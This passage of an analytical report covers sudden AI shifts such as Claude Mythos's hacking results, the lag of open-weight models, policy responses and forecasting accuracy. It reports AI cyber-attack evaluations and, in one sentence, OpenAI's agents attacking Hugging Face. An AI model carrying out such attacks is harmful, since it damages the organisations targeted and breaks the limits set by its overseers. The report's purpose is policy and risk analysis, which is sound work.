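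Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, but it is hard to say how far. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that models complete with 80 percent success. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, which raises expected yearly growth from a factor of about 2.8 to nearly 6. Mythos Preview beat even the faster trend, and it completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so the tests could not show its limit.

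People who followed these tests had some warning. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had described in December 2025 how models had begun to complete expert-level hacking tasks that year. Four months before Mythos Preview, an attentive bank or software company could have concluded that such a model was coming, though probably not that it would come in April.

Anthropic's public lead over other large laboratories was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement, and AISI found that it also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview could finish it in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. According to a forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, Anthropic had Mythos internally by February. If that is right, its technical lead was longer than 16 days. But anyone planning defences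 around Anthropic's restrictions would still have had to revise the plan before the end of April.

### Four open-weight models

Because nobody can recall published weights, the arrival of a comparable open-weight model matters more for security than the arrival of GPT-5.5.

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that it probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and got about as far in The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

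Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Business Standard reports that Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, found K3 comparable to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model probably did better on benchmarks than in practice, partly because Moonshot had run every test at maximum effort.

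A week after Kimi K3's launch, the British and American institutes published a joint test of its hacking skills, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not have obtained those results. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

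K3, an open-weight model, finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts. No model had finished that test before Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only 100 days earlier. Ten attempts are too few to compare success rates closely. A model with a one-in-five chance of success would finish at most one of ten runs about 38 percent of the time, and three or more about 32 percent of the time. The average number of steps is more informative, and by that measure K3 is slightly above Opus 4.6, a model from February.

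Low reliability also matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. With a 10 percent success rate, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 65 percent. AISI put the cost of one full run at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2, so ten attempts would cost hundreds of dollars. On a real network, though, each failed attempt would give defenders a chance to notice the attacker.

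Xiaomi, the phone and car maker, released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 21 September. *'Better than DeepSeek': Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro debuts as the top open weights model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model scored 46 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the highest of any open-weight model at the time and two points above xAI's closed Grok 4.6. The ranking is independent, but it does not measure hacking. Xiaomi says the model's reinforcement learning cost $2.62 million. Like DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, this covers only one stage of the work. Of the four models, this one came from the most surprising developer, although Xiaomi had been releasing MiMo models since 2025 and had released its previous large one in April.

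Moonshot AI began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights in early November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. In the company's own results, reported in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model scored 65.7 percent on a test of practical computer tasks, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2.

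Moonshot had also tried to make K3.1 Pro worse at hacking by removing security-related material from its training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the model solved 81.0 percent of the problems in Moonshot's internal hacking test, while a similar version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent. Nobody outside the company had verified these figures. If they are right, the removal doubled the failure rate, but K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than K3, apparently because general programming skill carries over to hacking. Anyone with the weights could also try to restore the missing knowledge with further training.

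### Why the estimates of the lag differ

An open model's lag in months is the time between the date a closed model first performed as well and the open model's release. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on the research group Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index when it was released on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind. The gap in points was 6.1, measured against GPT-5.4 Pro. It grew to 7.8 three days after K2.6's release, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, although K2.6 had not changed.

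In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take almost seven months rather than four. The frontier rises in jumps, so the same gap in points can correspond to quite different gaps in time.

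| Published | Test | Lag of the open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General index | About 3 months | Edwards and Emberson |
| May 2026 | General index | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson |
| July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months | AISI |
| July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Nearly 7 months for GLM-5.2 | AISI |
| October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

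The July figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its tests open models were catching up. AISI has few simulated attacks, so it treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks. A model may also stall in a simulated attack because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

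Open models can match the leading models on part of a task but fall far behind on the whole task. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones using slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model, then stalled around step 11. A test that covered only the early steps would have shown no lag.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, may explain why K3 did better on general tests than on hacking. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would contain few examples of that skill. The test results fit this explanation but don't prove the accusation, because K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot had put less effort into security tasks.

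The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The private results may exaggerate it somewhat, because testers often run open models through outside hosting services that can make them perform worse.

A larger problem with applying any of these figures to Mythos Preview is that they don't show how long open models will take to make the next advance. A four-month lag in June means that an open model had matched the best model from February, but the advances after February included an unusually large jump. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a counting method that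 puts GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind, because its score of 51 on Artificial Analysis's index matched that of GPT-5.4, but Fable 5 was already at 60.

It is unclear whether any open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by late November. Epoch AI's list of findings on open models, as of 26 November, included no such match on the general index. In mid-October, Epoch found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six or seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking. That puts it level with the frontier of mid-March to mid-April, which could be before or after Mythos was announced. Moonshot claimed that K3.1 Pro was close to closed models released well after April, which would imply that it had caught up with Mythos Preview in general ability, but a company's own benchmarks are not enough to establish that.

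Publishing a model's weights also does not let everyone run it. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3's weights fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, so running it requires owning or renting a rack of specialized hardware. Small models catch up later. FuneralAI, a satirical Chinese blog, claimed that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion parameters matched Opus 4.6 about six months after its release, and that hobbyists were running the Qwen model on gaming graphics cards. If the same holds for hacking, which the blog does not show, society's time to adapt would have at least two stages, because organizations with servers would get the capability first and people with a good home computer would get it some months later.

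### Warnings, a withdrawal and an open letter

The first official responses to Mythos Preview were warnings. In April AISI published its test results and recommended basic precautions such as prompt security updates and tighter access controls. It also issued guidance with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders could use AI and prepare for it. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK Safety Institute Finds Claude Mythos Can Execute Autonomous Enterprise Cyber Attacks* says the UK Business Secretary "reportedly" issued an emergency advisory to company leaders. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that financial regulators were still gathering information about frontier AI on 4 June, eight weeks after the announcement. Andrew Strait of AISI said then that open models might be only five to seven months behind frontier models.

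The United States went much further in June, when it abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over security concerns, according to Business Standard. Anthropic had released Fable 5 early that month. The withdrawal was temporary. Fable 5 was evidently back on sale by late summer, when FuneralAI complained that even the technology giants couldn't afford to give all their employees unlimited use of it.

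The US government could do this because Fable and Mythos ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. It had no such power over GLM-5.2, which came out the same month and which anyone could copy. The government could therefore act fastest against the models whose developer could already monitor and restrict them.

K3 exposed this problem a month later. The blog FuneralAI describes a US plan to restrict companies in the country from deploying open models, and an open letter against it from more than 270 technology companies and organizations, including Nvidia and Microsoft. K3 was not banned. The blog openly favors Chinese open models, but it attributes the companies' support to a self-interested wish not to depend on Anthropic. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since it sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model.

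The security argument for the restriction was fairly weak. A ban covering American companies would have kept K3 off large American cloud services, making it less convenient to use. It would not have stopped a criminal abroad, or a careful one in the United States, from running a downloaded copy. It would also have taken the model away from defenders. Supporters of a ban had their own interests at stake too, and Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that many of the people shaping the debate had reasons to play down the best open models.

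By then such models were in wide use. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that by mid-November Chinese models had led for 29 weeks in a row on OpenRouter, a service developers use to access many different models. The lead therefore began in late April, the month Mythos was announced. People's Daily is a state newspaper, and developers who shop around for cheap models are probably overrepresented on OpenRouter. Still, a restriction in July would have disrupted many existing products.

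China moved towards limits of its own in October. The Indian Express describes draft export controls that would ban exporting technology for generating malicious software with AI and restrict AI tools for finding flaws. The draft was still open for comment when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, so no such rule was in force when the company removed the security material from the model's training. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It could keep that modest promise and still release an open model as capable as the best closed one.

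### Did defenders use the time?

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models. The number of flaws they find in that time is a poor measure of how well they use it, because a flaw stays dangerous until users install the fix. Suppose open models catch up after six months, and a fix takes an average of two months from the discovery of the flaw to reach most machines. Defenders then have four months of useful searching, because the flaws they find in the last two months will still be open when attackers can use models that have caught up.

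The search for flaws seems to have gone well. AISI wrote in May that defenders had reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. Open-weight models also helped. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used them to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Decoder. But early access to Mythos Preview went to selected partners, which presumably already had some of the best security teams. A hospital or a small software firm would have benefited only indirectly, when a supplier sent it an update.

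Getting fixes to users looks like the weaker part of the defense. On 29 October, less than seven months after Mythos Preview, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes had become public but before users had received them.

This is a narrower skill than discovering unknown flaws, since a fix shows where the mistake was. It is still a bad sign for defenders, because Firefox is easier to keep updated than many other systems. Its maker, Mozilla, releases updates every few weeks, and most copies install them automatically. Many factory controllers and hospital devices wait months or years for a fix, and some never get one.

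## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The five cases differ most in how much the actor had to spend and in how much of the change lasted.

| Case | Actor and real resources | Warning time | First response | Capability ahead of trend? | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | OpenAI: about 300 staff, over $400 million a year for computing and data, Microsoft's backing | Over 8 months for the capability, none for the demand | About 5 weeks (New York City's schools) | No | Users, revenue, rival products, EU duties for general-purpose models |
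| DeepSeek, January 2025 | About 150 staff, a rich owner, perhaps 50,000 chips | 8 months from V2's price cuts, 10 weeks from R1's preview | 4 days (US Navy) | On cost, by a factor of two or three at most | Strong Chinese open-weight models; Nvidia's shares recovered by June |
| OpenClaw, from November 2025 | One programmer, up to $10,000 a month, other firms' models | About 2 months from the first code | Weeks (China's industry ministry) | No | Personal agents at large firms, which were probably coming anyway |
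| Share sell-offs, February 2026 | Algorhythm: about $6 million in market value | About a week from the fall in software shares | Same day (investors) | No sign of it | Little in freight; software shares stayed low for longer |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Anthropic: a leading laboratory | About 4 months from AISI's trends report | Within the month (AISI) | Yes, in hacking | The capability, which rivals soon matched and open models approached |

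Some public sign came before each case, but even the longest warning was only about eight months, shorter than many firms' yearly budget cycle. Most of the signs would have helped an official guess what a model could do, but not how many people would sign up or which shares would fall.

Mythos is the only clear case of a capability ahead of trend, and even it was ahead only on some measures. METR, which tests AI systems, estimated that an early version had about a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* treats that result as on trend, and the result at 80 percent reliability as modestly above it. AISI's hacking tests showed a larger jump, so a model can be well ahead of trend at one dangerous task even when its general capability is roughly on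 trend.

The first official responses were quick partly because they required little. Most were warnings, or bans on particular devices. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, though the administration had no specific authority to block a model's release.

### How a little-known actor gains reach

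OpenClaw shows what one person can do with models that others paid to train. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, describes a similar arrangement in personal computing, the internet and mobile phones, where use spread widely while production stayed with a few large firms. Coding agents make it even easier for one person to build on existing models, because they also write much of the software around the model. *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 129,134 GitHub projects for traces of these agents and estimated that 16 to 23 percent had adopted one, although the tools had emerged only in the first half of 2025.

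An actor who builds this way can emerge very quickly but has trouble keeping what they gain. The supplier can change its prices, as Anthropic did with a day's notice, or copy the product. Within a year of Steinberger's first version, most large AI firms had their own personal agent.

DeepSeek gained reach in the second way, by using published methods, and perhaps distillation, to catch up. Published methods fairly clearly contributed, but DeepSeek disputes that it deliberately copied OpenAI's outputs. The same dispute arose over Moonshot's Kimi K3 after Mythos. Even OpenAI owed a good deal to published work, since it built its GPT models on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers described in 2017. But putting published methods into practice is expensive, so this way is open to a well-funded firm and mostly closed to a lone programmer.

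The freight sell-off is the clearest case of markets and online attention amplifying an event. Algorhythm had no remarkable model that outsiders could test, either its own or another developer's. Attention also amplified the other cases. ChatGPT spread by word of mouth, DeepSeek's app topped the download charts a month after the technical paper that deserved more notice, and Moltbook brought OpenClaw to people who had never used GitHub.

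In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off social upheaval before any such AI exists. He draws on the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if its finances were sound. Jedlička's argument is theoretical, and he uses historical comparisons mainly as illustrations.

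Only the first half of that mechanism appeared in February. Investors acted on a belief about freight brokers, but the fall in C.H. Robinson's shares did not drive shippers away, and its profit later rose. A bank depends on its depositors' confidence every day, while a profitable broker can ignore its share price for a while. The prophecy came closer to fulfilling itself at Algorhythm, which raised money while its shares were high. A software company that needed to refinance its loans that spring would also have been more exposed than C.H. Robinson, because worried lenders charge more.

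### Small, or only unknown

None of the five cases clearly shows a small, independent actor making a lasting change to a field. OpenAI comes closest, but it spent more in 2022 than most start-ups ever raise, and it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power.

Most investors had not heard of DeepSeek, but it was not small, and it depended on Nvidia's chips. Steinberger had few resources by any relevant standard, but OpenClaw could do nothing without someone else's model, and the large laboratories had already begun the change that outlasted it. Algorhythm had little money and was little known, and hardly anything in the freight business changed because of it. Anthropic was neither small nor obscure, and belongs in the comparison only because its model was unexpectedly skilled.

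The cases therefore support a weaker version of the strong claim. A firm the public has never heard of can lastingly change a field if it or its patron has hundreds of millions of dollars. This is still uncomfortable for governments, since DeepSeek met that description and most officials missed it. But it is much more manageable than if any programmer could do it, because firms with that much money buy chips, hire researchers and usually publish, all of which leaves traces.

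The weak claim doesn't depend on any of these resources. A press release from Algorhythm made investors reconsider an entire industry, and two of the richest technology companies competed to hire Steinberger.

### The argument that change will be slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so by "normal" they do not mean unimportant.

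They separate four steps: researchers invent a method, firms turn it into products, people and organisations decide to adopt them, and use spreads through the economy. Different constraints limit how fast each step can happen, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system still has to test whether the system's advice is safe, work out who is liable when it is wrong, and change how staff work.

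Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. This is a serious objection to Yudkowsky's scenario, because a drug would still need clinical trials even if recursive self-improvement worked exactly as he described. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use the same example but ask whether trials could be made faster, so they do not regard the limits as permanent.

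The available figures mostly support the view that AI spreads slowly through firms. On one question in a US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited in August 2026. If the share keeps rising by the same number of points, half of American firms will use AI in a little under five years. If it follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, half will use it in about three and a half. Both estimates are rough because the percentages are rounded. They suggest that firms' first use of AI will spread over years, which is much slower than the months in which a model can become famous but faster than a forecast of "decades" might imply. The question also counts firms that use AI for only one small task, and reorganising a business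 around it will take longer.

Software should be the hardest case for the slow view, because programmers adopted AI early and can change their tools easily. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to reduce distortion from hidden AI use in the comparison group. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 percent more commits (saved bundles of changes), but worked on only 50 percent more projects and made only 30 percent more releases.

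Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and release what the AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows how strongly this limits the result. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort spent on checking and releasing it, both set to 1 at the start. Output is then

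Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

In the paper's model, if human effort stays the same, output rises by 21 percent when AI doubles the code and by only 26 percent when AI produces an unlimited amount. The 26 percent ceiling is not fixed, because AI can also take over part of the model's later stages. An AI that reviewed code as reliably as an experienced programmer would raise the ceiling considerably.

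Demirer and colleagues also looked for the extra software in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of them failed to find even a modest audience. The researchers could not tell whether the additional apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which may account for much of the benefit. Still, the evidence is fairly discouraging for small actors, because AI has made it much cheaper to enter the market but so far has not made it easier to get noticed there.

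Broader measures show little sign of upheaval. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, observes that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American growth was average and unemployment was under 5 percent. Experts also expect a long delay between capability and use. Sarma and colleagues report a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. But the 2116 estimate was 48 years earlier than the previous survey's, so the 69-year gap is weak evidence about how long deployment will take.

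### Harm, prices and imitation

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that many disruptions do not require broad adoption. One criminal group with a good hacking model can do damage while hospitals are still negotiating their first AI contracts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where they write that attackers can skip the slow process of adoption by organisations, and that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They still think AI is a normal technology, because something similar happened with the early internet, when teenagers brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. On their account, an obscure person can cause sudden harm even if the economy changes slowly.

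Share prices can move even faster. The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much* reports a survey in which 80 percent of firms said AI had not affected their productivity or employment. Yet an index of North American software shares fell 15 percent in January 2026, its worst month in 17 years, before the release of the tools that supposedly caused the February sell-offs. Investors were trading on profits they expected years later, so slow adoption did not protect software companies.

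Only a few people have to decide to imitate a competitor. DeepSeek's V2 led much larger Chinese firms to cut their prices within weeks, whether or not many customers had switched. OpenAI took 16 days to match part of what Mythos could do. In both cases, only a handful of managers and engineers had to act, and they already had the skills.

The figures on firms, releases and growth concern productivity and jobs, where thousands of organisations must change how they work. They are not evidence against a sudden cyberattack, price war or market panic, and the evidence for those events is no reason to expect mass unemployment within a year. That evidence is stronger for fast price moves and fast imitation, which have happened repeatedly, than for hacking, where it comes largely from controlled tests. OpenAI's own agents carried out the large attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so it is not an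 example of a criminal using a copied model.

Chegg falls somewhere between the two. Losing customers is an ordinary economic disruption, but Chegg lost them quickly because each student could cancel without waiting for a committee or a safety test. It is probably better to divide the cases by whether the people who need to change their behaviour can do so alone. Firms that sell to individuals can expect less time to adapt than firms that sell to hospitals or banks.

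The figures so far also cannot settle whether AI's effects will grow slowly over decades or accelerate sharply, because slow growth in 2026 is consistent with the early stages of both. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that effects which arrive gradually at first do not prove that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for the longer curve therefore has to rest on the bottlenecks themselves, and its strength depends on how many of them AI turns out to ease.

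Slow diffusion may even make surprises from small actors more likely. According to Outlook India's *AI's Real Test Is Diffusion, Not Disruption* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in February 2026 that even if AI development stopped, the technology could have a much greater economic effect than it had so far, because companies were slow to adopt it. If he is right, a good deal of AI's capability is still unused. ChatGPT and OpenClaw both came from repackaging capability of this kind.

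### Famous cases and forgotten ones

Choosing famous cases biases the comparison. Attention mattered in all five, but a case without attention would not have become famous. The five cases also don't show how many other actors tried to get noticed. If many actors try, the chance that at least one will surprise everyone can be high even if each one's chance is tiny.

The apparent link between resources and lasting effects may also be partly an illusion. A large laboratory's model can become famous because it is good, whereas a company worth $6 million usually needs an unlikely burst of attention, which tends to fade. Among famous cases, small actors would then look less durable than large ones, even if small firms' products generally lasted just as long.

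The failures are easy to forget. AutoGPT was famous for a few months in 2023, then faded. Humane, a start-up founded by two former Apple employees, raised more than $200 million for an AI assistant worn on the chest, which its admirers hoped would replace the smartphone. It went on sale in April 2024. Ten months later Humane sold most of its assets to HP for $116 million and shut the service down. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran a small American AI company, announced Reflection 70B, which he called the best open-weight model in the world. Outside testers could not reproduce his results, and he apologised within days.

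Money was not enough for a lasting change either. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and built a chatbot to compete with ChatGPT. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and the company turned to selling AI to businesses. If the table included Inflection alongside DeepSeek, resources would look necessary for a lasting change but a poor predictor of it.

Looking only at famous product launches also leaves out quieter successes. In 2012 two graduate students at the University of Toronto and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, entered an image-recognition contest with a neural network they had trained on two gaming graphics cards. Their error rate was about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up, and within two years nearly all the leading entrants were using similar networks. This case fits the strong claim better than any of the five from 2022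 to 2026. Two graphics cards are not enough to train a frontier language model today, but another neglected method might still be cheap enough for a small team to test.

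## How forecasters handled these shifts

On 7 October 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024), which collects forecasts from the public, asked whether a Chinese organization's language model would rank in the top three on Chatbot Arena within twelve months. It gave Alibaba, 01.AI and Zhipu AI as examples. The combined forecast of the 88 people who answered stood at 30 percent on 23 January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 took third place. Nvidia's shares crashed four days later.

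Forecasters often grade a probability with the Brier score,

B = (p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. The crowd scored (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens, so on this question the crowd did about twice as badly as a person who knew nothing.

One bad score is weak evidence that a crowd is poorly calibrated. A crowd is well calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. For example, three in ten of the events to which it gives 30 percent will happen. It will score 0.49 on each of those three and 0.09 on each of the other seven, for an average of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50 percent. Testing a crowd's calibration therefore takes many questions. If a well-calibrated crowd gives 30 percent to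 each of 50 unrelated events, between 9 and 21 of them will usually happen. If 25 happen, the forecasts were very probably too low.

The forecasters deserve more criticism for how slowly they updated. The crowd's forecast was 30 percent three days after DeepSeek released R1 with test results close to those of OpenAI's o1. The 88 forecasters had made 231 forecasts in 108 days, an average of fewer than three each, so probably many of them had not looked at the question since the release.

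The forecast was about a leaderboard, not the stock market's reaction to one, so even at 100 percent it would not have given an investor a reason to sell Nvidia.

### Two tournaments and a panel

In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus, a public forecasting website, to run a tournament on AI progress with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found that the forecasters had underestimated scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. When he pooled all the questions, these errors cancelled out and the forecasts looked unbiased.

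The forecasters were not very accurate. On a question about a quantity, each participant spreads probability over a range of values and scores well by placing a lot of it near the true value. Spreading it evenly over the whole range earns zero. The average score in the tournament was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site, and about 30 percent of the forecasts scored worse than an even spread. When the forecasters were too optimistic, they tended to be far too optimistic, and the true value fell in the bottom tenth of their range more often than in the next four-tenths. Some of this inaccuracy has little to do with AI, since several computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

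The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its 169 participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports probabilities for that outcome of 2.3 percent among superforecasters and 8.6 percent among experts. These forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84.

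Scores on three other AI benchmarks were higher than most participants had expected. Across all four results, superforecasters had given the actual outcome an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. Better language models raised all four scores at once, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening.

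The participants were too optimistic about some technologies. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which asked about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that never predicts a shock scores well in quiet years, so a good average score is no reason to use it to plan for shocks.

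*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that superforecasters and specialists argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's mind about long-run threats.

By 2026 the institute was asking a standing panel about METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and estimates how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which a model is estimated to succeed 80 percent of the time. As in AISI's hacking tests, length means how long the task takes a person, and the model may need only minutes.

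*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. When the survey opened, the record 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the best model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. In under three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year. Anthropic had announced the model before the survey began, so attentive panelists knew that a strong model was coming but not what its measured horizon would be.

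The experts' median implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, based on a curve fitted to METR's data. At that pace, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April would reach about 4.3 hours by the end of December. The trend again looks like a better guide than the panel, although the year-end figure is not yet known.

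The panel's longer forecast is harder to understand. The median expert gave 2030 as the date for an 8-hour horizon. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 means doubling every two and a half to three years, several times slower than the pace the same experts expected for 2026. The experts may have good reasons to expect a sharp slowdown, or few of them may have compared their two answers.

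### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. An early milestone is the "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, reports that three of the forecasters behind the scenario moved their median dates for this milestone later during 2025, which implied that the scenario's timeline was too early. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier again. An assessment of the scenario in December 2025 would therefore have been much harsher than one made four months later. FutureSearch has an interest in this account, since for most of 2025 the others were moving towards its more cautious dates.

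The median Metaculus date for "weakly general AI" also moved later. It was around 2026 in the months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, and August 2028 on Metaculus's own list of questions by July 2026. Sarma and colleagues describe the opposite movement over a longer period, with Metaculus estimates for general AI shrinking from about 50 years away to about five.

Forecasters may have moved the date later because they read the conditions more carefully, rather than because progress slowed. To count as weakly general, a single system must do well on school mathematics, pass a conversation test modelled on an old chatbot competition, and learn the 1980s video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. Laboratories have little commercial reason to build one system that does all three.

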